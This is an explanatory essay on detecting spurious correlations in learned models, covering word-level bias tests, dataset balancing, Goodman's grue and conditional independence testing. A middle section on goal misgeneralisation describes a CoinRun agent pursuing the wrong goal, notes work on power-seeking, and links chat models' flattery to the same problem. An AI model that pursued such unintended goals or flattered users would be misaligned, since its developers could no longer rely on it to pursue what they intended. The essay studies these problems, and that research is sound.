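# Checking whether a learned model relies on spurious properties: methods, circularity and the limits of proof

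## What would have to be checked

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the right answer and a property that the developers never meant the model to use. A model trained on such data can reach correct answers by relying on that property for as long as the correlation holds. Researchers study this under several names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, complain that the research communities behind these names mostly cite only their own work.

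*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts the case of a model that was meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals but had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Each hospital put the token in a slightly different spot, and the hospitals had different rates of pneumonia, so the token's position predicted the disease quite well.

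### Cows and camels

Most such models come out of supervised training. Developers collect inputs, such as photographs, and label each one with the answer they want. A network with a great many adjustable numbers turns each photograph into a guess, and a training algorithm changes those numbers slightly and repeatedly until the guesses on the training photographs mostly match the labels. Developers don't specify which aspects of a picture the network should use. The network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the guess, and the patterns that these activations come to respond to are its learned features.

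*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network reduces its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the algorithm finds. According to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), ordinary training favours the spurious property when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn, as the colour green is easier to learn than the shape of a cow.

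The example goes back to Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, though people often retell it as if someone had trained this very network. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but not cow. The paper's measured result is about wild animals photographed by fixed, automatically triggered cameras. A classifier got 19% of the pictures wrong at camera sites it had trained on and 41% at new sites. Cropping each picture down to the animal reduced the errors to about 8% and 20%. A gap remained even with most of the background removed, so either the background left in the crop was enough to cause it or something else about the sites, perhaps the lighting, mattered too. The camel half of the example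 does have some support in ordinary data. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) compared the camel and kangaroo pictures in CIFAR100, a standard collection of small labelled images, and found the camels more often in deserts.

Anyone can spot the background by looking through the photographs, but not every property is visible this way. Suppose the cow pictures came from a good camera and the camel pictures from old phones, so the cow pictures have a higher resolution, and the training code shrinks every picture to the same small size before the network gets it. The two sets then look equally sharp, but shrinking leaves faint traces that depend on the picture's original size.

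In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images. Its real photographs were JPEG files of many sizes, while its generated images were uncompressed and came in a few fixed sizes. To test whether a detector relied partly on JPEG compression, they ran uncompressed photographs of real faces through it. It classified 80% of them as real, 95% after light compression, and all of them after heavy compression. Only the compression had changed, so the detector must have been responding to it. When they retrained on images matched for compression and size, average accuracy across different image generators rose from about 72% to 83%, using less than a quarter of the data.

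### Four claims

Call the property that the model is meant to respond to the essential property, E. Here E is which animal the picture shows. A spurious property, S, is any non-essential property that goes with the right answer in the data, so background is one and resolution is another. Someone who says that a classifier "has no problem with backgrounds" could mean any of these:

1. S is independent of the label in the dataset: knowing the background gives no help whatever in guessing the animal, or P(label | S) = P(label).
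2. The model does not encode S: nobody can recover the background from its activations better than by guessing.
3. The model does not rely on S: changing the background alone never changes the output.
4. The model relies on no non-essential property at all.

S and the label are independent in the dataset only if they have no statistical relationship, linear or nonlinear. Mutual information is a convenient measure of this. It is the amount that knowing S reduces uncertainty about the label, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses this measure and distinguishes between decorrelating a property and degrading the input. Blurring every photograph, for example, doesn't decorrelate the background color from the label, because a blurred pasture is still green.

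Showing that background is independent of the label in a dataset does not show that a model trained on it ignores background, though the two claims are easily confused. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of four kinds of picture: cows in high-resolution pasture, cows in low-resolution desert, camels in low-resolution pasture and camels in high-resolution desert. Half of the pictures with each background show cows, as do half of the pictures at each resolution, so neither background nor resolution alone predicts the label. Yet a network could classify every picture correctly without using the animal, by answering "cow" for high-resolution green and low-resolution beige and "camel" for the other two combinations. Changing any picture's background from pasture to desert, or the reverse, while keeping its resolution would then flip the network's answer.

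The same network shows that a model can rely on a property without encoding it, at least at the layer under inspection. Let its last layer hold a single number, 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel". Half of the pictures that produce a 1 are green, so the number carries no information about the background. (Earlier layers do carry it, as the pixels themselves must.)

The construction is borrowed from *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022), which uses words. In its toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so each of the four words appears once with each label. A model that memorises the pairs scores perfectly in training and then classifies "not very good" as positive.

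A model can also encode a spurious property without relying on it. If training on the earlier data, in which 90% of the cows stand on grass, produced a network that responds only to the animal's shape, swapping backgrounds would change none of its answers. But the background would still be correlated with the label in the dataset, and the model would still encode it in the sense that anyone who read "cow" off the last layer and guessed "grass" would be right nine times in ten. A less artificial case is a correction method called deep feature reweighting. As Delzer and Bender describe it, developers refit only the network's final layer on a small balanced set of examples, which reduces reliance on the spurious property. The layers below keep whatever they encoded about that property because they are not changed.

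Accuracy alone won't show whether a network relies on a spurious property. Test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and, as Delzer and Bender note, often contain the same spurious correlations, so the network that classifies by colour does well on both.

### Relying on E alone

The fourth claim needs a more exact statement. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and E(x) for the essential property of that input. The model relies on E alone if there is some function g such that

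f(x) = g(E(x)) for every input x.

This is equivalent to a condition on pairs. For any two inputs x and x′,

if E(x) = E(x′), then f(x) = f(x′).

The model must give the same output for any two photographs of a cow, whatever else differs between them. A model that labels both photographs "cow", with 0.99 confidence when the cow is on grass and 0.6 when it is on sand, passes if "output" means the label but fails if it means the confidence score.

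The condition doesn't require the model to be right. A program that answers "camel" to everything satisfies it. More importantly, the condition's strength depends on which inputs "any two inputs" covers. If it covered only the training pictures, a network that classified them all correctly would pass even if it relied only on the colour of the ground, because it would give one answer to all the cows and another to all the camels. The condition can detect this reliance only if it covers pictures that are missing or rare in the dataset, like the cow on the beach.

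The statement about E alone is harder to check than the other three because it doesn't mention S. To test for independence, encoding or reliance, a researcher first names a property and then looks for it. The statement about E covers background and resolution, but also file compression, the time of day, the height of the horizon and properties nobody has a word for. One pair of cow photographs with different outputs refutes it, but checking a list of suspected properties, however long, doesn't establish it, because the list may be incomplete. This also assumes that someone can write E down, which is itself difficult.

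Grommelt and colleagues, who studied detectors of generated images, warned that other biases may remain after matching compression and size. GenImage takes its real photographs from one collection, while some of the image generators had trained on another, so a detector might learn the difference in style between the two. *Stay-Positive* (2025) reports that two other detectors classified images as real when they had been compressed with WEBP, a different format from JPEG. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes several shortcuts present at once in general image collections, face datasets and chest X-rays, and says that suppressing one might amplify the others. If so, a repair could improve a model's result on a background check while making the model worse overall.

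### What counts as spurious

Researchers draw the line between essential and non-essential properties in different places, and their choice changes what a check has to find. Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish three definitions in research on language.

Under one definition, a correlation is spurious if it exists for no good reason. For instance, the word "cat" goes with the label "contradiction" in a well-known dataset of sentence pairs. The difference in resolution between the cow and camel pictures is clearly spurious under this definition, since it comes only from who owned which camera. Grass is less clear, because cows eat it and so have a good reason to stand on it. A checker who uses this definition might not flag the background as spurious, and Schwartz and Stanovsky call the definition somewhat subjective.

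Others call a correlation spurious if it fails to generalise, which Arjovsky and colleagues take to mean that one doesn't expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. Whether a correlation is spurious then depends on where the model will be used. Grass is fine for a classifier that will only ever work on one green farm. Bell and Wang add that no correlation survives in all possible data, so a demand for generalisation everywhere would make every correlation spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues propose a method that compares several sets of training data, for example one country where 80% of the cows are on pasture and another where 90% are, and favours whatever stays stable. This works only if the spurious correlation varies between the sets, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes explicit. If the cow pictures have the better resolution by the same margin in both countries,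 resolution looks as stable as the shape of a cow. Even variation may not be enough. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds a small mathematical version of the problem, with animal and background matching 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in three sets, and warns that methods of this kind may still accept solutions that use spurious features.

The strictest definition counts every correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious. It comes from work on text, where each feature is a word, and the reasoning is that any word can mislead in some context, as "amazing" does when said sarcastically. Applied to images, the definition would count the correlation between a hump and the label "camel" as a fault in the dataset. Yet the four-way dataset above would pass a check of background and resolution, because those features predict the label only in combination. Schwartz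 and Stanovsky argue that dataset builders would then have to balance combinations of features too, and that balancing all of them leaves nothing to learn from.

Published papers differ widely in why they call a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang coded the justifications in 287 papers, allowing several per paper. Failure to generalise came up in 44%, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harm in 28% and difference from human judgement in 18%. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the causal definition that is standard in statistics. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class, a definition that combines a fact about the dataset with a fact about the model.

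Ye and colleagues call things like background, texture and secondary objects "non-essential". This term is easier to work with because it assumes nothing about what the dataset contains or what the model does with it, but somebody has to decide what is essential. Bell and Wang seem right that the data rarely determine this, and that the answer reflects what the developer wants the model for.

### Goals with companions

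AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, faces the same problem with goals instead of animals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, with a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

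The reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the developers specify the right one, because "get the coin" and "go to the end" call for the same behaviour in every training level. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the goals that fit what a system does in training. Observing the system in training can't narrow that set any further, so an agent with the wrong goal looks correct until it reaches a situation where the right goal calls for different behaviour.

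It is unclear how much the experiment shows about goals in a stronger sense. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the examples so far establish only that systems behave as if they had learned the wrong goal. The evidence for chat models is weaker still. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post on training these models from human preferences, treats goal misgeneralisation, shortcut learning and spurious correlation as names for one problem. It describes that problem as a likely contributor to the models' flattery and long-windedness.

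In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the researchers knew which property to separate from the goal, because they had set up the correlation themselves.

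## Testing a dataset property by property

Unlike the CoinRun researchers, a developer with an ordinary dataset usually doesn't know which property to suspect. One response is to list every property that a program can count and test whether each one correlates with the label. Text suits this approach best, because every word is a property that a text either has or lacks. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) develops such a test for words and gives a simple account of how the correlations get into the data.

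### One word at a time

The account starts with what a clean dataset would look like. Take texts with one of two labels, y = 1 for positive and y = 0 for negative, and let x_i = 1 mean that word i occurs in the text. Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word should carry any information about the label:

p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 1/2 for every word i.

They call tasks of this kind competency problems. The assumption is the strictest definition of "spurious" in mathematical form, so even the correlation between "amazing" and good film reviews counts as spurious. Gardner and colleagues grant that a developer who only wants to sort reviews would benefit from using that correlation, but they want to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, as a competent speaker does.

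Real datasets violate the assumption because people choose what goes into them. Gardner and colleagues model this choice as rejection. A person draws a text from an unbiased supply. If it is negative and contains "amazing", she puts it back with probability r and draws again. Otherwise she keeps it. They claim only that the outcome resembles what human bias produces, not that anyone builds a dataset this way.

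Suppose she draws 200 texts that contain the word, 100 of each label. She keeps all the positive ones and 100(1 − r) of the negative ones, so the positive share of what she keeps is

p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

The share is 1/2 with no bias and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. If she throws back one negative text in ten, r is 0.1 and the share is 1/1.9, or about 0.526. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't help, because the observed share only gets closer to 0.526.

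To test a word, count its n occurrences and call the positive share among them p̂. If there is no bias, p̂ varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so the statistic

z = (p̂ − 1/2) / (1/(2√n))

is the number of standard deviations by which the word exceeds an even split. A large z is evidence of bias.

The threshold on z depends on how many words one tests. At a significance level of 0.01, about one unbiased word in a hundred crosses it by chance, which would mean some 280 false positives in a vocabulary of 28,000. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which for 28,000 words raises the threshold from about 2.3 to about 4.96.

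This has a price. Setting the expected share 1/(2 − r) equal to the threshold gives the number of times a word must occur before the test can be expected to notice it:

n = (z(2 − r)/r)².

| Rejection probability r | Expected positive share | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | about 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | about 8,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | about 970,000 |

Even with 8,900 occurrences, the test has only about a 50% chance of detecting the bias, because the observed share falls below its expected value about half the time. The variance of the observed share is p(1 − p)/n, which here equals (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n), so a 98% chance of detection requires about 17,500 occurrences. The test can miss much larger biases in rare words. A word that occurs in 100 texts passes if fewer than about 75 of them are positive. A word that passes may therefore still predict the label, and because most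 words are rare, the test can rule out only large biases for most of a vocabulary.

### What the test found

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). With three labels, the unbiased share is 1/3 instead of 1/2. They tested all 28,000 words at the 0.01 level with the Bonferroni correction, and a very large number crossed the threshold.

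Some of these words were already notorious, like "nobody", which almost always appears with one label. Others are words few people would suspect. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These words favor one label only slightly, but they occur so often that chance can't explain the imbalance. Earlier studies had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log(p(y | x_i)/p(y)), which measures how strongly a word favors a label but doesn't account for how often the word occurs. That ranking misses "for" and "to", and it puts words that occur only once at the top unless someone picks a cutoff.

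The number of flagged words is a poor measure of how biased a dataset is. When Gardner and colleagues tested a random 24% of SNLI, many fewer words crossed the threshold, even though no one had corrected the data.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether the correlations affect two language models, ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a dataset of the same kind. They gave each model a single word as its only input, first in place of one sentence and then in place of the other, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to a label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points, probably because RTE has about a hundredth as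 much data as SNLI.

Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word in a sentence. The two groups of words also differ in more than z. "Nobody", for example, might push a model towards contradiction partly because of its meaning. The experiment makes it likely that the models learned the correlations, but it doesn't measure how often they change an answer to a real question.

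A high z does not make a correlation spurious. Gardner and colleagues also tested whether verb-preposition pairs predict if a phrase belongs with the verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or with the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). The pair "have" and "of" was strongly correlated with the noun. They don't count this as an artifact because English grammar nearly always requires that reading, a judgment that had to come from a person who knew the language.

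A developer who finds words that appear more often with one label may try to repair the dataset by having people make small edits to the texts and label the results. According to Gardner and colleagues' analysis, the edits should flip the label about half the time, whichever word is involved. Their proof assumes that words, edits and label changes are all independent, which they doubt is achievable with human editors. In one set of edited yes/no questions, the median rate of label changes per word was 0.43, and nearly all words fell within the range expected by chance. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews were about as lopsided as the originals. For example, if a word stays in the reviews while their labels flip, its share of positive labels goes from 0.526 to 0.474. Pooling the edited reviews with the originals would cancel the bias for words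 the editors didn't change, but training only on the edited reviews would reverse it.

### Pairs of words

Even if the repair balances every word, pairs of words can still determine the label, and the test won't detect this. Schwartz and Stanovsky's toy training set of "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad" is an example. A model that has memorised these pairs can only guess when it sees "good" by itself.

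The obvious next step is to balance the pairs too. Schwartz and Stanovsky show what goes wrong with a second table, for the logical function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It is really the first table again. Write 0 for "very" and 1 for "not", 0 for "good" and 1 for "bad", and 0 for a positive label and 1 for a negative one:

| Text | As digits | Original label | Label of the added copy |
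|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| very bad | 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not good | 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not bad | 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

Balancing the pairs means adding a copy of each text with the opposite label. Every text then occurs once with each label, and no model can do better than guessing. This removes the memorised pairs, but it also removes the evidence that "not" reverses the meaning of "good", because in these four texts the two can't be told apart. Schwartz and Stanovsky generalise this to any dataset of texts. If the longest text has n words, then balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing to learn, since each whole text is one of the combinations. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and keep enough of the signal.

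Long before that point, there are too many combinations to test. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs and 3.7 trillion triples. Correcting for all the pairs with the Bonferroni method raises the threshold on z only from about 4.96 to about 6.6, which is tolerable. The main problem is that most pairs rarely occur. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a pair occurs in 35 texts that are all positive. The chance of this for an unbiased pair is 1 in 2³⁵, or about 1 in 34 billion, which is still higher than the corrected threshold of 1 in 39 billion. The test therefore doesn't flag the pair, even though it predicts the label perfectly in those texts.

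### Whether balance is desirable

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that a fully balanced dataset would be bad. People leave most of the context out of what they write, and readers fill it in with defaults. Asked who the president of the United States is, a reader in 2022 would say Joe Biden, but the right answer is Donald Trump if the conversation is about 2019 and Josiah Bartlet if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*. Another default is that people are happy when they receive a gift. These defaults are correlations that fail in some contexts, so fully balancing a dataset would remove them and prevent the model from learning what usually holds.

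They make an exception for social stereotypes, where developers have good reason not to want a default. They also accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and helps models generalise, but they object to treating it as a full solution.

One of Schwartz and Stanovsky's examples shows how badly a model can go wrong by relying on a default. They gave a sentiment classifier a sentence whose writer had found, to their "great surprise", that a film was different from what they expected. It's unclear from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for tracing a prediction back to the input all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that abstains or asks the user here. That seems right, but a model can only abstain sensibly if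 it has some signal, other than the default, that the context is missing.

### Some property always matches

The trouble with combinations is not special to language. Take any dataset of N inputs, all different from one another, with labels y_1 to y_N. Define a function h as follows:

h(x) = y_i if x is the i-th input in the dataset, and h(x) = 0 for any other x.

This function matches every label. If cows have label 1, it amounts to the property "is one of these particular cow photographs", which the developer does not want the model to respond to. The construction fails only if the same input occurs with different labels, as in the fully balanced table above, or if every input has the same label, in which case no property can predict the label better than any other.

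Many functions usually match a dataset's labels perfectly. As 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, explains, k yes-or-no features give 2^k possible inputs and 2^(2^k) possible functions that assign a yes or no to each. With ten features, there are 1,024 inputs, and the number of functions has 309 digits. A dataset of N distinct inputs fixes a function's value on those inputs but not on the rest, so 2^(2^k − N) functions match the labels. Even if the dataset contains 1,000 of the 1,024 inputs, about 16.8 million (2²⁴) functions remain. If the labels are correct, the essential property E is one of them. The others all agree with E on the dataset but differ from it on at least one input outside the dataset.

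So the claim that no non-essential property is correlated with the label is false for practically any dataset worth training on. The claim has to be restricted to a property class, meaning the set of properties that a given check can detect. For the test on SNLI, the class is the presence of single words. A check of all word pairs covers a larger class but still leaves out triples, word order and sentence length.

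More data would expose h, since it gives the wrong answer for every new cow. An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman is harder to rule out. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two hypotheses imply different colors for the first emerald examined after t.

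The same trick works on the cow photographs. A picture is "cowmel" if it was taken before 2030 and shows a cow, or if it was taken in 2030 or later and shows a camel. In any dataset that exists today, being cowmel matches the label "cow" perfectly. Adding another million pictures this year wouldn't change that, and no statistic calculated from the pictures and labels can distinguish being cowmel from showing a cow.

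An obvious objection is that "grue" is contrived, because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" doesn't. Goodman answered by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" needs a time, because a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. The two languages are symmetrical, so neither grammar nor meaning gives a reason to prefer "green". Goodman said that people are entitled to prefer it because they have used it in far more of their past predictions, which he called entrenchment. This may describe what people do, but it offers little reassurance about an image classifier, which starts from pixels and has no history of using English words.

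### Ducklings and swans

*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats Goodman's emerald and Watanabe's own "ugly duckling" as two cases of a general theorem. Watanabe had named the ugly duckling theorem in 1969, after the Andersen story. If two things are more alike the more properties they share, and every way of grouping things counts as a property, then any two different things are exactly as alike as any other two, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

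For example, suppose three pictures show a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on sand. Counting each group of pictures as a property, the two cows share two properties, because they are both in the group of just those two and the group of all three. The cow on grass and the camel on sand also share two, their own pair and the group of all three. With n things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) properties.

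Nobody believes the conclusion that all different things are equally alike, so philosophers have looked for the premise to drop. One option is to deny that every grouping is a real property. Quine (1969) was pessimistic about this because it requires first settling what counts as a property. He thought the natural answer, that things share a property only if they are significantly similar, was no clearer than similarity itself. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, argues that some well-known restrictions on properties don't avoid the problem. Under one of them, nothing has more than one property, so all different things are again equally alike. He would keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

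The weights have to come from something other than the three pictures. A learner that weighted all properties equally would have no basis for grouping a new cow with the old cows instead of with the camels.

### Properties that a network can learn

A good reply to the whole argument is that training favours functions that are simple in some sense. No ordinary training run would produce a network that relies on being cowmel, so a checker can ignore the astronomical number of bizarre properties and look only for those that the network could plausibly learn. This reply works against h and similar properties, and it is why testing a dataset for single words is worthwhile.

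But a preference for simple functions also makes some spurious properties more attractive. Gardner and colleagues discuss this informally in terms of sensitivity, the number of features that would each flip a function's output on a given input if changed alone. A function that looks for one word has a sensitivity of 1, whereas XOR on two features has a sensitivity of 2. When there are many features, a random sample almost never contains two inputs that differ in only one of them. The data then don't show how sensitive the correct function is, and a function of low sensitivity may fit them perfectly. A learner biased towards simple functions may learn that one even when the correct function is highly sensitive, as one would expect in language, where a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Making small edits to the texts helps because it adds the closely matched inputs that the sample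 lacks.

Whether a property is simple also depends on the learner. Faint traces of JPEG compression are obscure to a person looking at photographs, but the detectors that Grommelt and colleagues tested had learned to respond to them. A list of properties that seem simple to people, such as single words or the colour of the background, may therefore leave out some that are simple for the network.

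The set of learnable properties probably changes with the model too. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that more powerful models exploit subtler correlations. They point to datasets like HellaSwag, whose builders filtered out examples that were easy for a neural network. The first models scored 47% on it, and larger ones reached 93% within a year or two. These scores alone don't show whether the larger models had found subtler correlations, become better at the task, or both. If Schwartz and Stanovsky are even partly right, though, a developer who checked a dataset for the properties one model could learn would have to check it again before training a stronger model on it.

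## Statistical independence and randomised data

A developer can also test the trained model directly by checking whether its output is statistically independent of a property such as the background. However, even a perfect classifier fails this test if the property is correlated with the correct label in the test data.

If 90 of 100 cows and 10 of 100 camels are pictured on grass and the rest on sand, a classifier that makes no mistakes answers "cow" for 90 of the 100 pictures on grass and 10 of the 100 on sand. The share of pictures that are both on grass and called "cow" is 0.45, but would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under independence. Dividing the difference, 0.2, by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.5 × 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.8 between grass and the answer "cow". The answers of any classifier that labels all these animals correctly will have this correlation with grass.

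The better question is whether the output depends on the background among pictures of the same animal. In symbols, the output f should be independent of S given E:

P(f | S, E) = P(f | E).

The model should give cows on grass and cows on sand the same distribution of answers, and the same goes for camels.

Requiring unconditional independence would make the model worse. Suppose a classifier does not use the background, and labels a fraction a of the cows and a fraction b of the camels as "cow". It then gives that label to 0.9a + 0.1b of the pictures on grass and 0.1a + 0.9b of those on sand. Independence requires these fractions to be equal, which is true only if a = b, so the classifier cannot use the animal either. A classifier that uses the animal can meet the requirement only by using the background as well. For example, it could label every picture correctly except for 80 of the 90 camels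 on sand, which it labels as "cow". Its accuracy would be 60%, the highest possible on this dataset for a classifier that meets the requirement.

As with the earlier condition on pairs of inputs, a model that labels all its training pictures correctly passes this test on those pictures, whatever properties it uses. The developer therefore has to test the model on new pictures, and she learns more from its confidence scores than from its labels alone.

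### Which way the causes run

Conditioning on the right answer is correct for cows and camels, but not for every task. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, explain why. They call a model counterfactually invariant to S if

f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′,

where X(s) is the input as it would have been if S had had the value s and nothing else had interfered. Ordinary data contain only one member of each such counterfactual pair, so Veitch and colleagues work out what invariance implies for data that people can actually collect. The answer depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

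In a photograph, the animal causes the pixels. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting a film's star rating from a review, where the reviewer's opinion shapes the text and the film's genre is the spurious property. In such cases, an invariant model's output is independent of S given the label. If the labels record E correctly, this is the same test as before.

Now suppose a model reads product reviews and predicts how many "helpful" votes each will get. Here the text causes the votes. Let S be the review's sentiment, and suppose that book reviews tend to be positive and that book buyers also cast more votes. An invariant model's output is then independent of sentiment without any conditioning, but conditioning on the votes would create a correlation between them. Among reviews with many votes, a badly written one probably got them because it was about a book, so it is probably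 positive. A model that uses only writing quality would therefore fail the conditional test even though it ignores sentiment.

If sentiment and votes are correlated only because of how someone selected the reviews, for example by keeping only those with either many votes or positive sentiment, the right test instead conditions on the label. Fairness researchers call the conditional requirement equalised odds and the unconditional one demographic parity. A model usually can't satisfy both, so a developer needs to know how her data came about to choose the right test.

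A model can pass even the right test without being invariant. The network described earlier answers "cow" for high-resolution green pictures and low-resolution beige ones. On new pictures in which animal, background and resolution are all independent of one another, it calls half of the cows on grass "cow" and half of the cows on sand "cow". It therefore passes, yet swapping the background of any picture flips its answer. The test misses this because it compares groups, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. Veitch and colleagues add that the test can also fail when some values of S, such as snow, never occur in the data, or when an unrecorded factor influences both S and the input.

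### Shuffling

Testing for unconditional independence is fairly easy. Suppose a model answers "cow" for four pictures with grass backgrounds and "camel" for four with sand backgrounds. If the answers are unrelated to the background, every way of assigning four "grass" tags to the eight pictures is equally likely. There are 70 ways, and only one puts all four tags on the pictures called "cow", so the probability of this result by chance is 1/70, or about 1.4%. For larger datasets, a computer shuffles the tags several thousand times and counts how often the association is at least as strong as in the real data.

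This is a permutation test. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, point out that permutation can always control the false-positive rate of an independence test, whatever the distribution of the data. The developer may use any measure of association, but her choice determines which kinds of dependence she can detect. Simple correlation, for instance, would miss the dependence between brightness and confidence if the model's confidence dropped equally for very dark and very bright pictures.

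If E has only two values, the conditional version is just as simple. One shuffles the tags among the cows and, separately, among the camels, then combines the results.

The test is harder to apply when E is continuous. Suppose a model estimates a cow's weight from a photograph, and heavier cows are more often on grass. No two cows weigh exactly the same, so there are no groups to shuffle within. The developer could group the cows into 10-kilogram bands, but within the band from 600 to 610 kilograms, the heavier cows are still slightly more likely to be on grass, so an accurate model's estimates correlate slightly with grass. With enough pictures, the test will wrongly indicate that the model relies on grass. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer cows in each.

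Shah and Peters proved that no conditional independence test solves this problem in general. If a test's false-positive rate is at most α for every conditionally independent distribution with a continuous conditioning variable, then its chance of detecting conditional dependence is also at most α for every dependent distribution. This holds for any sample size and any significance level α. At the 5% level, such a test does no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

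The proof hides one variable inside another. Suppose the weight estimates depend on the background, and we change each cow's recorded weight by less than a billionth of a kilogram so that its far decimal places encode "grass" or "sand". The altered weight now reveals the background, so the background can't add any information about the model's estimate. The estimate and the background have become conditionally independent given the altered weight, though the data are almost unchanged. A test that detected the original dependence would also report dependence in the altered data, which would be a false alarm. A test could be designed to use the far decimals, so the full proof uses many codes and shows that, for any given test, at least one goes undetected.

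Nobody's scales hide the landscape in the ninth decimal place, so it is tempting to dismiss the result. But ruling out such cases is an assumption about the data, and the theorem shows that a useful test needs some assumption of this kind. Shah and Peters offer one that is easier to judge than most, in a test that they call the generalised covariance measure:

1. Predict the model's output from E, using any regression method.
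2. Predict S from E in the same way, with grass as 1 and sand as 0.
3. For each picture, multiply the two prediction errors to get R.
4. Compute T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Under conditional independence, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the regressions are accurate enough. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors in estimating the true averages must shrink faster than 1/n. The developer still has to trust her regressions, but that is a more familiar problem than guessing the whole distribution. The test can also miss a dependence on grass if the model overestimates heavy cows on grass and underestimates light ones by the same amount, because the products can then average zero.

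The theorem also doesn't apply if the tester knows the distribution of S given E. The tester can then draw new backgrounds from that distribution and compare the real data with the simulated data, much as in a permutation test. Nobody knows this distribution for natural photographs, but a developer who assigns the backgrounds at random does know it.

### When a test finds nothing

A valid test may fail to detect that a model relies on a spurious property because it had too little data. Suppose a model correctly labels 47 of 50 cows on grass and 43 of 50 on sand. The difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, so it isn't statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +20 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a very serious one.

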